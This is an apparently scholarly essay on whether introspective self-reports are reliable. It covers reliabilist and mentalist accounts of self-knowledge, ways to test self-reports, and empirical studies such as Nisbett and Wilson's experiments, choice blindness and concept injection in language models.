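The critics want Ines to have, among other things, an accurate idea of how she reached her answer. Silins distinguishes how often people's introspective judgments are true from how often people are right in thinking that they are introspecting at all. For Silins, an introspective judgment is one that a person makes about her own mind in a way that nobody else could use to make it. Ines might be right about her mood 90 times in 100 and still be wrong about how she judges it, because she thinks she notices a feeling when she actually goes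 by the tone of her emails.

The two kinds of accuracy are connected, as Silins shows with a case attributed to Rogers Albritton. Members of a fraternity show a new student a razor, blindfold him, and tell him that they will draw it across his throat. They then touch him with an icicle, and for a split second he believes that he is in pain. Someone who thinks introspection is never wrong could reply that the student didn't introspect, because he relied on what they had told him. But suppose he also judges by introspection that he learned of his pain by introspection. If he didn't introspect the pain, this second judgment is false. So he has made an introspective mistake either about his pain or about how he came to believe in it.

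Silins also uses a 2005 experiment by Brian Wansink and colleagues, in which some participants ate soup from bowls that slowly refilled without their knowledge. Those with the refilling bowls ate 73% more than the others, but when asked twenty minutes later, they gave similar estimates of how much they had eaten and similar ratings of their hunger and fullness. Silins infers that they felt fuller than the others but judged their fullness by the soup they could see, as an onlooker might. If asked, they would presumably have said they were going by how they felt.

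This is a vivid illustration but rather weak evidence. Dubious research practices have cast suspicion on much of Wansink's work, although Silins notes that the detailed critique by van der Zee and colleagues does not directly challenge this experiment. The sight of soup still in the bowl may also have made people feel less full, in which case their ratings were accurate. Silins thinks this unlikely, because beliefs seem to have much smaller effects on experience in other studies, but can't rule it out. Settling the question would require a measure of how full people felt that didn't depend on their ratings, and the amount of soup they ate is only an indirect one.

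Silins argues that even if people are often wrong about whether they are introspecting, they can still know that they are doing so in good conditions. Forged hundred-dollar bills may be so common that nobody can know they are holding a real one, but people can still know that they are holding a penny. Likewise, someone who is starving can know that she is judging her hunger by how she feels. This supports judging a process by how reliable it is in favourable contexts. But a penny looks nothing like a hundred-dollar bill, and extreme hunger feels unlike mild hunger, so in both examples the person can recognise the good case. If neutral and leading questions seem alike to Ines, these examples don't establish that she knows.

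### When Ines learns about leading questions

A reliabilist can partly agree with the critics. Perhaps Ines needs no evidence that today's context is good, but would lose her justification if she had evidence that it was bad. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater.

Silins gives a reason for treating ignorance differently from contrary evidence. Someone who has never heard of allyl hexanoate, a compound used in pineapple flavouring, can know that her chewing gum doesn't taste of pineapple, even though she doesn't know that the gum contains little of the compound. A chemist who knows what the compound does, and can't rule out that the gum contains it, may be worse placed to know that it doesn't taste of pineapple. Silins thinks that people who read about the soup experiment could similarly lose their knowledge of when they are introspecting, while people who have never heard of it keep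 theirs.

Suppose Ines learns that half the questions she gets are of the form "You're not irritated, are you?" and that she always agrees with them. It matters which answer she has just given. On the earlier figures, when she is asked 100 neutral questions, she says she is irritated 18 times and is right 14 times. She says she is calm the other 82 times and is right 76 times. When she is asked 100 leading questions, she says she is calm every time and is right 30 times.

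| What Ines believes | Right after neutral questions | Right when half the questions are leading |
|---|---|---|
| "I am irritated" | 14 of 18 (78%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| "I am calm" | 76 of 82 (93%) | 106 of 182 (58%) |

Her discovery gives her a reason to doubt that she is calm, but not that she is irritated, because leading questions never make her think she is irritated. Suppose that, after a neutral question, she correctly believes she is calm. If she can now recognise leading questions, she can rely on the 93% figure and keep her belief. If she can't, the best figure she has is 58%, and she would be rash to keep believing it as firmly as before.

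In the second situation, Ines seems to lose knowledge by learning something true about herself, while an equally suggestible colleague who has never heard of the problem keeps hers. This is strange but not absurd, since a driver who correctly believes that he sees a barn should also become less sure if someone tells him that the district is full of barn façades. Ines can now avoid many mistakes, even if she also loses some true beliefs.

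Reliabilists find it harder to explain why she loses her justification. Nagel points out that Goldman assessed the processes that sustain a belief as well as those that first produced it. Once Ines has heard the warning, she can keep her belief only by setting the warning aside, and people who set aside good warnings are often wrong. But if only neutral questions count, she will still be right 93% of the time when she thinks she is calm, even after setting this warning aside. To say that she is unjustified, the reliabilist has to count all the occasions on which people disregard warnings, a much broader range than the one that originally made her belief justified. The alternative is to make the absence of defeaters a separate requirement, and then justification doesn't depend on reliability alone.

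Ines could also decline to answer whenever she thinks a question might be leading. She would tell her colleagues less, but what she did tell them would be more reliable. Silins distinguishes a source that is often wrong from one that often gives no answer. A neighbour who hardly ever replies, but is nearly always right when he does, is still a good person to learn from. Ines therefore has a practical reason to want what BonJour thought she needed, whether or not knowledge requires it.

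### Experiences as their own evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel argued in a 2011 book that people are prone to ignorance and error even about their current conscious experience. Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, grants this for the sake of argument but thinks people might have excellent evidence and be bad at using it.

On what Smithies calls the simple theory, having an experience justifies a person in believing that she has it. If her neck feels cold, that feeling gives her justification to believe that her neck feels cold. She doesn't need an inner representation of the feeling, which could misrepresent it. Perceptual experience, by contrast, can misrepresent the world. Someone who hallucinates a dagger has an experience that represents a dagger in front of him, and this gives him some justification for a false belief.

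Smithies calls a mistake like the hallucinator's a brute error, meaning a false belief that is properly based on evidence that justifies it. A basing error is a false belief that is not properly based on such evidence. In Smithies's version of the icicle case, someone threatens you with a red-hot poker, then touches your neck with an ice cube, and you believe that your neck feels hot. Your neck feels cold, so you have justification to believe that it feels cold, not hot. You make a basing error because you fail to use that justification, perhaps through no fault of your own. Smithies thinks all introspective errors about experience are basing errors, including those of patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but believe they can see.

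The view combines two claims about any experience E:

- A person has introspective *justification to believe* that she has E if and only if she has E. Smithies accepts this.
- A person has an introspectively *justified belief* that she has E if and only if she has E. Smithies rejects this, because people may fail to use the justification they have.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples challenges the first claim. People disagree about whether they constantly feel their feet in their shoes, even when they aren't paying attention. On Smithies's view, those who happen to be right have justification for their belief and their opponents don't, although neither side seems to have done better. Smithies answers that people may be unable to use their justification in such a hard case. Ideally they would believe the truth, but given their limitations, it may be most reasonable by ordinary standards to suspend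 judgment.

The theory naturally describes what happens when Ines feels irritated and a leading question makes her deny it. She had justification to believe that she was irritated but didn't use it. When she answers a neutral question correctly, she may well have used it. But whether she knows depends on whether her belief is properly based on the feeling, which for Smithies requires the belief to be suitably sensitive to it. Her belief is sensitive when people ask neutrally and much less so when they don't. So we still have to decide which contexts count, even if justification itself has nothing to do with reliability.

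The theory also doesn't help a colleague who has to decide whether to believe her. Whatever her mood is, she has perfect justification to believe the truth about it, but he can't feel what she feels, so he can't tell whether her report is based on that justification. He needs to know how often she is right when people ask her the way they asked today. Smithies doesn't claim otherwise, and largely leaves aside Schwitzgebel's worry that a science of consciousness can't rest on such unreliable reports. That worry is about whether hearers can rely on the reports, and a theory of what speakers have justification to believe doesn't answer it.

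Smithies and the reliabilist also describe defeat differently. Smithies is inclined to say that when Ines learns about leading questions, she keeps her justification for believing that she feels calm, but the discovery may prevent her from using it. The reliabilist says she loses that justification. The disagreement makes little difference to whether she knows, because both can say she no longer has a justified belief.

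### What is special about Nick's knowledge

In the Nick and Nora case, a device makes Nora's beliefs about Nick's thoughts of gin as reliable as his own. Gertler thinks Nick's beliefs are still better justified, and that reliabilism therefore misses what is special about self-knowledge. Michaelian accepts that their beliefs are equally justified, and argues that Gertler's account of the difference fails.

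Gertler explains Nick's advantage with Burge's idea that a judgment about a thought can contain that thought. Nick's belief contains his thought about gin, but Nora's can't, because the thought is his. Michaelian changes the example. Nora disables whatever Nick normally introspects with, and connects the device so that it also gives Nick the belief that he is thinking about gin. The device now produces his belief in the same way it produces hers. Michaelian argues that Gertler must then say that Nick's belief doesn't contain his thought either. By the same reasoning, if everyone introspected with tiny implants, nobody's beliefs would contain the thoughts they were about, even if people were as reliable as ever. Michaelian objects that this makes introspection "a sort of magic".

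Michaelian would rather say that the right kind of causation is enough, so Nora's belief contains Nick's thought too. This would mean that one of her thoughts is partly in Nick's head. To make this seem less strange, Michaelian cites Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps information in a notebook that arguably holds some of his beliefs.

Gertler has a simpler reply than this suggests. Even with the device attached, the thought is still Nick's. If he judges "I am thinking about gin", he thinks about gin in making the judgment, which makes it true whatever prompted it. Nora also thinks about gin when she judges that Nick is thinking about it, but that doesn't make her judgment true, so if the device broke, she could be wrong and he could not. A reliabilist who counts possible cases as well as actual ones can recognise this advantage, though only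 for the narrow class of judgments that make themselves true.

Ines has no such advantage about her irritation, because her belief doesn't contain the feeling. After a leading question, a friend who can see her face may well know her mood better than she does. Reports like hers seem to be special because the speaker has a way of finding out the truth that other people normally lack, and how well it works can vary. In any case, Gertler's argument compares Nick's justification with Nora's. Michaelian notes that Gertler doesn't deny that Nora knows what Nick is thinking, so the argument gives no reason to deny that Ines knows her mood.

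### Two women with the same state of mind

BonJour and reliabilists disagree about whether Ines knows, even if they agree on all her figures and agree that she can't tell a neutral question from a leading one. Reliabilists can concede only what Goldman already did, that Ines may not know that she knows.

Smithies also disagrees with reliabilists about justification. In one thought experiment, a demon deceives people about everything around them, but their experiences are exactly like ours. Their perceptual beliefs seem as justified as ours, although nearly all of them are false. Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem. Smithies thinks such cases support mentalism, the view that a person's mental states alone determine what she has justification to believe.

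The same disagreement arises in a more ordinary case. Two women have exactly the same mental states and are equally suggestible. One works where nine in ten of the questions she is asked are neutral, and the other where only half are. A visitor asks each of them neutrally how she feels, and each correctly answers that she is irritated. A mentalist would say they have the same justification. But if a reliabilist counts every question people actually ask them, the first woman's process is right 84 times in 100 and the second's only 60, so perhaps only the first is justified.

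According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Juan Comesaña replies to the demon case that "reliable" can mean either reliable in our world or reliable in the demon's. On the first reading, the demon's victims are justified. This distinction doesn't help with the two women, because they live in the same world. To give them the same verdict, a reliabilist would have to assess both on the same range of questions, regardless of what their own colleagues ask. If only neutral questions count, both women score 90, and the reliabilist can agree with the mentalist that they are equally justified, though for a different reason.

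## How the reliability of a self-report can be tested

To establish figures like Ines's 90 and 30 for a real person, an investigator needs a record of what the person said about her mood on each occasion and a record of what her mood actually was. The first is easy to compile, but the second has to come from a source other than her word.

The reliability of a self-report about a mood, a mental image or a faint itch is hard to test because the report is often the only evidence there is. By contrast, someone who doubts a thermometer's reading can put another thermometer in the same water.

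### Checking reports against more reports

If the investigator compiles the second list from Ines's own reports, the two lists will match on every line, and she will score 100 however inaccurate her reports are. The test is circular because the investigator has assumed that her reports are accurate in order to find out whether they are.

Asking Ines twice isn't much better. Suppose she is right 90 times in 100 whatever her mood, and her mistakes on the two occasions are independent. Both answers are then right 81 times in 100 and both are wrong once, so they agree 82 times. If someone is right only 10 times in 100, her answers also agree 82 times, because both are wrong 81 times and both are right once. The rate of agreement therefore can't distinguish a reliable person from an unreliable one. In practice the mistakes won't be independent either, because whatever misled Ines the first time,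 such as a wish to seem easy-going, is probably still influencing her a minute later.

Contradictions between reports are more informative than agreement. If Ines says that she is irritated and a moment later says that she has been calm all day, at least one of her answers is wrong. More reports from the same source can therefore show that it is unreliable, but not that it is reliable.

Schwitzgebel (2004), who doubts introspective reports, recommends considering whether training people to introspect would make their reports more reliable. Training might well steady their attention and give them a common vocabulary. But trainees may also learn to give the answers their trainer expects, in which case they would agree with one another even if they were wrong. To find out whether the training worked, the investigator still has to calibrate the reports, which means checking them against something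 other than the reports themselves to learn when they can be trusted.

### Outward signs of the state

In *Experience, Meta-Consciousness, and the Paradox of Introspection*, Schooler and Schreiber (2004) accept that there is no ideal standard for judging introspection. They propose checking how closely people's reports vary with the surroundings, behaviour and bodily responses that normally go with an experience. They apply this test to mental imagery, mind-wandering and enjoyment, and find that reports seem accurate in some situations and depart from the experience in others.

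Mind-wandering is a good case for the method because its effect on reading comprehension can be measured. Schooler, Reichle and Halpern asked people to read for 45 minutes and press a button whenever they noticed that their minds had wandered, which they did about five times on average. The experimenters also interrupted them occasionally to ask whether their minds were wandering at that moment, and readers said yes more than 11% of the time. How often a reader said yes strongly predicted how badly she understood the text, which would be hard to explain if readers had been making up their answers. But a reader's failure to press the button is poor evidence that she is paying attention.

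However, the result doesn't give a percentage of correct answers. Some readers may have found the text difficult, concluded that their minds must have been wandering, and done badly on the test because the text was difficult.

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested reports of enjoyment in a 1991 experiment by comparing people's ratings of five strawberry jams with those of expert tasters. The correlation was about 0.5 for people who simply rated the jams, but below 0.2 for those who first listed reasons for their preferences. Experts are a doubtful standard here, since a person can enjoy a jam that experts rate poorly. A later experiment with art posters used people's later satisfaction and behaviour instead. People who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it two weeks later, and less likely to have hung it up, than people who had not.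 Perhaps analysis made them misjudge what they liked. But it may also have changed what they liked for an hour or so, in which case their reports were accurate when they gave them.

Researchers can also compare a report with bodily signs from moment to moment. Earlier studies often found only weak links between people's reported feelings and their expressions or physiology, partly because the studies compared one person with another. Iris Mauss and colleagues (2005) instead tracked each person continuously during a funny film while she turned a dial to show how amused she felt. After correction for measurement noise, the dial ratings had an average correlation of 0.89 with facial expressions of amusement, 0.57 with skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and 0.25 with heart and circulatory activity. The correlations with facial expression ranged from 0.21 to 1.32 across individuals.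 No real correlation can exceed 1, so the correction evidently produced values that were too high for some people, and the average of 0.89 may be too high as well.

The method has been less helpful with imagery. People who rate their mental images as vivid often do no better at tasks that seem to require imagery. Their ratings may be inaccurate, but people may also mean different things by "vivid", or do the tasks without using images.

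All these tests assume that the outward sign goes with the state. We know that smiling goes with amusement largely because amused people have told us so, which threatens to make the tests circular again. The best answer is to start with cases that nobody seriously doubts. Someone who has just hit his thumb with a hammer is in pain, and a child who squeals over a long-awaited present is pleased. Investigators can find out which signs go with such states and then use those signs where the report is in doubt. They could learn how Ines looks and sounds when she is plainly furious, and look for the same signs when she denies being irritated. They would still have to assume that the signs mean the same in both cases, and signs can change their meaning, as laughter does when it expresses relief.

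### Abilities that depend on self-knowledge

Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, looks to people's abilities for an outside check on introspection. She takes the problem from Goldman (2004), who divided it into two tasks. The first is to specify the conditions under which introspection works well, and the second is to specify the contents, or kinds of mental description, that it tends to get right under those conditions.

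In one of her examples, a birdwatcher focuses a pair of binoculars by judging whether things look fuzzy to him and turning the wheel until they look sharp. Someone ordering a pizza judges how hungry she feels and picks a size. A parent with too many errands to run before closing time notices that her thoughts are racing and slows down to plan properly. In each case the person succeeds, and a natural explanation is that they know what is going on in their own mind.

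Spener calls such abilities introspection-reliant. She proposes that it is rational to regard an introspective judgment as knowledge when doing so helps explain why the person has such an ability in her present situation. The person doesn't have to use the ability. A diner who gauges her hunger correctly was able to order the right amount even if she leaves without ordering. A lucky success doesn't count, because an ability has to be repeatable in similar situations.

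On this view, people get a great deal of feedback on their introspective judgments without comparing them to any instrument, such as whether the bird comes into view or the diner goes home full. Schwitzgebel had suggested that people are so confident about their own experience because nobody ever corrects them. Spener replies that everyday success and failure correct them all the time. She compares this to a voice in your head that tells you every morning whether the bus will be late. If the voice is nearly always right, you will reasonably come to trust it, even over the radio.

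Ines doesn't get this feedback on all her answers, though. If she says she is fine after a leading question, the colleague who wanted to hear this goes away content, and nothing corrects her. Feedback therefore doesn't support her confidence in those answers. People also misjudge their own abilities, as psychologists have shown for eyewitness testimony. Spener welcomes such findings because science can use them to correct the everyday view of what people can do, and therefore of what they know about themselves.

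Spener's account also helps determine how precise a judgment we should trust. Diners often leave a last slice or wish they had ordered a little more. To order roughly the right amount, they need to know only whether they are very hungry, moderately hungry or hardly hungry, so their success isn't evidence that they can judge their hunger more precisely. She concludes that introspection tends to be accurate for moderately detailed judgments, such as "I'm not seeing things clearly". These are more informative than "vivid pain now" but don't go as far as theoretical claims, such as the view that emotional experience is entirely bodily.

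One difficulty with inferring self-knowledge from success is that a person may succeed without consulting her state. A diner who is very hungry on nine evenings in ten can order a large pizza every evening and be right 90% of the time. Spener allows that people often order by habit, but the argument requires only that they sometimes go by how hungry they feel. To find those cases, an investigator should look at evenings when the diner is more or less hungry than usual.

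The other difficulty is that the state may guide the action without the person making any judgment about the state. Many cameras focus by adjusting the lens until the contrast in the image is greatest, without forming beliefs about their own states. A birdwatcher's hand might respond to blur in much the same way. The parent who slows down is a better example for Spener, because it is harder to see how she could decide to think more carefully without noticing how she was thinking. Similarly, if Ines puts off difficult conversations when she is irritated and gives her irritation as the reason, and if the conversations she does hold go well, that is fairly good evidence that she can tell when she is irritated.

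### Setting the state and then asking

An investigator can also put someone into a state and then ask about it, and so know the correct answer in advance. The investigator has to mix these trials at random with trials that are the same except that the state is absent. Otherwise a person who always said yes would get a perfect score.

The most direct test is to try to produce a state in people and see whether they report it, but this assumes that the intervention produces the state. Erin Strahan and colleagues showed people words such as "thirst" and "dry" too briefly for them to notice. They then drank more than other people, but didn't report being thirstier. Perhaps they were slightly thirstier and failed to notice it. Or perhaps the words affected how much they drank without making them thirstier, and their reports were correct.

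It also assumes that the person can't work out the right answer from anything except the state itself. If an experimenter irritates Ines by having someone insult her, she may report irritation only because she assumes that anyone would be irritated. Her report would be a confabulation, which is a sincere report made up to fit the situation rather than based on the state it describes. It would also be true, so counting correct answers wouldn't reveal the problem. The experimenter should therefore use a cause that she can't observe or guess. This is easier to arrange in a language model, where investigators can add a known pattern to the model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything, a method called concept injection.

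Suppose a reporter, human or not, detects a planted state in 20% of the trials that contain it and raises a false alarm in 1% of the trials that don't. How often the reporter is right depends on how common the state is.

| | 100 planted and 100 clean trials | 100 planted and 9,900 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| State present, reporter says yes | 20 | 20 |
| State present, reporter says no | 80 | 80 |
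| State absent, reporter says yes | 1 | 99 |
| State absent, reporter says no | 99 | 9,801 |
| "Yes" is right | 20 of 21 (95%) | 20 of 119 (17%) |
| "No" is right | 99 of 179 (55%) | 9,801 of 9,881 (99%) |

In the balanced test, "yes" is excellent evidence and "no" is barely better than a coin toss. When only 1 trial in 100 is planted, it is the other way round, although the reporter is no better or worse at detecting the state. In general, if *h* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of trials in which the state is present, the share of "yes" answers that are right is

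*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For this reporter, "yes" is more often right than wrong only if the state is present in more than about 1 trial in 21.

The reporter's overall score is misleading in both tests. The reporter is right about 60% of the time in the first and 98% in the second, but in the second it could have scored 99% by always saying no. This is another reason to follow Buijsman and assess a belief by cases with the same content. Even then, the reliability of a "yes" varies with how common the state is in the surroundings. A process reliabilist who counts 95% as enough and 17% as too little must say that the same reporter's "yes" is justified where the state is common and unjustified where it is rare.

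Investigators should therefore publish the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that others can work out how often a "yes" would be right in their own circumstances. They also need many clean trials, in which the state is absent, to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If a reporter raises one false alarm in 100 clean trials, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the state is present in 1 trial in 100 and the reporter detects it 20% of the time, its "yes" could be right anywhere from nearly 90% of the time to less than 4%.

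### Whether reports can be measurements

A more sceptical argument is that introspective reports can't meet even the minimal conditions for scientific measurement. A measurement has to pick out a property of a thing and label it in a format that other people can use. The history of the thermometer suggests what this takes. The first thermometers showed only that one thing was hotter than another. Investigators then found fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water under specified conditions, which let them match one instrument to another.

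Reports of experience seem to lack fixed points. Suppose that a triangle appears on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and people rate how clearly they saw it. In an easy task they also say whether anything appeared, and in a harder one they say whether it was a triangle or a square. Their clarity ratings tend to rise with their confidence in their answers, so the same flash gets a higher rating in the easy task. If the flash produces the same experience in both tasks, people are giving one experience two ratings. Even the point at which they say they saw nothing shifts with the task and with what they are paid.

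Unlike temperature, experience may also lack a single definite value at a given time. Someone who imagines a house may be unable to say how many windows it has, perhaps because the image has no definite number of them. If so, investigators can't treat two different answers from her as a sign that her introspection is faulty.

The sceptic also objects to checking reports against behaviour or brain activity. Scientists disagree about which of these show that an experience is conscious, so anyone who picks one as the standard has already taken a side in the debate that the reports were meant to settle. Investigators will then discard reports that conflict with the standard and learn nothing new from those that agree with it.

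Spener could reply in several ways. The birdwatcher only has to judge that things look sharper than they did a moment ago, which doesn't require a scale that works across tasks, and the sceptic can grant that people make such comparisons quite well. No one needs a theory of consciousness to see that he has found the bird. People may also apply a stricter standard when they rate clarity in the harder task, just as we use different standards when we call a child tall and when we call an adult tall. Each rating could then be accurate by its own standard, though investigators would have to know the standards before they could compare ratings.

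A report can also be useful even if it agrees with another measure. A thermometer that matches the laboratory's best instrument adds no information in the laboratory, but we can take it home. Similarly, if Ines's reports match her facial expressions and skin conductance in an experiment, we could use her reports to learn about her mood on days when nobody is measuring these. The sceptic will answer that the match may not hold outside the experiment, since small changes in the task alter what people report. The real disagreement seems to be about whether each new task needs its own validation. The sceptic expects that it does, whereas Spener expects certain favourable conditions, such as being alert and undistracted, to recur across many abilities.

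They are closer on the theoretical disputes that the sceptic has in mind. Spener thinks that introspection is the wrong way to settle questions such as how wide the clear centre of the visual field is. Her conclusion that people can know they have a headache or feel very hungry holds up fairly well against the argument about fixed points. Ines's belief that she is irritated might too, although how annoyed she has to be before she calls it irritation may vary with who is asking.

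### Carrying a result into new conditions

A test covers only some occasions, and we can extend its result to others only if we have reason to think the differences between them don't matter. Knowing how the source works can give us that reason. We know that the liquid in a thermometer expands with heat whatever room it is in, so we don't need to test it in every room, and we can expect problems in an oven. If investigators knew what Ines's judgments about her mood respond to, they could predict which changes in her circumstances would affect those judgments.

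For many self-reports this knowledge is hard to get. In *Introspection, What?*, Schwitzgebel compares introspecting to taking in a poster at an academic conference. A visitor looks at the poster, listens to the presenter, asks questions, and rejects interpretations that seem too foolish. This takes many mental systems, none specific to posters. If judgments about one's own mind draw on a similar mixture, a good test result for one kind of question may not carry over to another, because a different mixture may produce the answer. If the judgments instead came from a simple mechanism that does one job, like the one Nichols and Stich propose for beliefs, a good result would justify much wider conclusions.

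When nobody knows the mechanism, investigators have to vary whatever might plausibly matter, such as the wording of the question, who asks it, how tired the person is, and what she stands to gain from one answer. They should choose these conditions before they know which ones she reports accurately in. But if someone's reports fail in 14% of situations, a random sample of 20 situations will still miss all of the failures about one time in 20. A random sample also supports conclusions only about the range of situations it came from, so a test that used only neutral questions gives no assurance about leading ones.

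Tests should also vary how people are asked. Spener (2021), in *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception*, distinguishes introspective access, a mental capacity comparable to memory, from introspective method, a deliberate procedure that uses it. The reliability of the capacity is a separate question from the reliability of the procedure. The readers whose minds wandered gave much fuller information when the experimenters interrupted them than when they had to notice the wandering themselves. So a poor result may be due to the procedure, and a good one may depend on a procedure that nobody will use outside the laboratory.

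Finally, investigators have to check that asking doesn't change the state. Schooler and colleagues had people listen to part of Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, and those who continuously monitored how happy they felt were less happy afterwards than those who just listened. Mauss and colleagues checked their dial by showing the same film to a second group who didn't use it. The two groups didn't differ significantly in facial expressions, bodily responses or later ratings of amusement, so using the dial probably did little to change how amused people were. The check matters most when investigators use reports to learn about times when nobody is asking. If being asked whether she is irritated irritates Ines, she may be right every time she says yes, but her answers will exaggerate how irritable she is when people leave her alone.

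## Where human self-reports are accurate and where they fail

Self-reports about why one did something are the least trusted kind, largely because Nisbett and Wilson argued in a 1977 paper that people explain their choices with everyday theories.

### What influenced a choice

In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, 52 shoppers were asked which of four identical pairs in a row was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when interviewers asked about it.

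Other participants named causes that had made no difference. Some students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. Some participants reversed cause and effect. Students who watched an interview with a cold, intolerant teacher disliked his accent, looks and mannerisms much more than students who watched the same man being friendly. They said these traits had made them dislike him.

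Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an example or a number to pull later estimates towards it. Sixty students guessed how people at their university had behaved on average in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This information shifted some estimates a lot and others not at all, yet the students reported relying on it moderately in every case.

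If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people should report causes accurately when the common theory happens to fit the case, and outsiders should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions. Women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor, in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted the effects. For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects and the outsiders' predictions correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did no better or worse.

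On this evidence, a single procedure is highly reliable for one kind of judgment and useless for three others. A reliabilist who counts only the relevant contexts could say that a woman knows that good exam results raised her estimate of the applicant's intelligence. But she wouldn't have privileged self-access, a way of learning about herself that is more accurate than an outsider's judgment from the same public evidence. Nisbett and Wilson similarly propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

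The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only five points, one for each detail in the file. A correlation of −0.31 is then compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.79. The experiment also compares averages. Each woman saw only one version of the file, so nobody could tell how much the spilled coffee had affected her, and a woman who correctly reported an unusual reaction could have looked mistaken. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the women did have some access to their own mental processes.

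Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of the real influences were no more accurate than their participants' reports. They also recognised that the experiments don't show that people could never be accurate, since people might do better if told beforehand to attend to their own thinking.

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, think the stocking experiment doesn't even show that the shoppers were wrong. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right, and each time prefers the current pair unless it seems worse than the one before. If the pairs are identical, she will choose the one on the far right. She is going by quality, as she says, and can truthfully deny that she chose by position. They compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one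 without being unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

This is a good reply about the stockings, although the shopper is still wrong to think her pair is better than the others. It doesn't help with the teacher's accent. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influences, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much there is.

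*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on more philosophical grounds that sceptics have mistaken what introspection is about. On this view, a person could introspect the process of deciding but not its psychological causes, and the sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and looking back. This may show that introspection itself is not unreliable. But a colleague who asks Ines why she left the meeting still needs to know whether to believe her answer, whatever we call the process that produced it.

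### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a conjuring trick to catch individuals making up reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly switched the photographs, handed over the rejected one, and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately on 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, they detected at most 26% of the switches. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces were very different. Johansson and colleagues called this failure choice blindness.

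People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Others mentioned features of the face they had really chosen, so part of the original reason sometimes survived. One participant reported choosing a woman because she smiled, although the woman in the photograph now on the table looked solemn.

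Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the change but were too polite to say so. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss the change when experimenters account for attention, engagement with the task and social effects. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present the method in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to resume Nisbett and Wilson's project, which many researchers had cited but none was continuing.

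Johansson and colleagues mention the radical possibility that people confabulate their ordinary reasons too, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Suppose people explain a choice by looking at what they seem to have chosen and saying what they like about it. If nobody has switched the photographs, the features they like now are probably much the same as those that attracted them a few seconds ago, so their explanation will often be right. A switch can make this method fail, much as a barn façade fools Henry, but such switches are rare in ordinary life. A reliabilist could therefore accept many of these explanations as knowledge, even though people aren't remembering why they chose.

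### How people weigh what is in front of them

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with averages by studying each person's own choices. Their American participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine listed features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts to simplify the choice. The researchers fitted statistical models to the choices to estimate the weights and methods people had actually used.

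For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. But excluding everyone who did this lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When 147 decision scientists were asked to predict the correlation for homes, their average guess was 0.44.

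People were less accurate about their method. Depending on the study, 35% to 47% correctly said which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% for random guessing. These beliefs were far more accurate than chance but still false more often than true, so they do not meet the usual reliabilist standard. This fits Spener's view that introspection is better at moderately detailed judgments than at very precise ones.

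To find out whether people were just inferring the weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below that of the people who made the choices. Those people therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test for awareness.

Morris and colleagues think the difference plausibly comes from introspection, but it could also come from memory. Someone who hates traffic may have known this for years, and could report it without noticing how she made these particular choices. Morris and colleagues found that observers who resembled the person in characteristics such as age and background did no better than other observers. That counts against the idea that people relied on assumptions they shared with similar people, but each person may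 still have relied on memories of her own past preferences. Asking people for their weights before they make any choices, as Nisbett and Wilson recommended, could test this. For a reliabilist, a good memory of one's preferences would still be a source of self-knowledge.

The conditions also favoured accurate reports, because the features were in plain view, the choices were repetitive, and the experimenters had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that people had no reason to think about, and asked only afterwards. So both sets of results can be right. People seem able to report how much weight they gave to features they deliberately compared, but much less able to report influences that never struck them as reasons.

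Even under these conditions, individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the characteristics Morris and colleagues measured, including people's ratings of their own insight into themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate. So someone who feels that she understands her choices well is not much more likely to be right about them.

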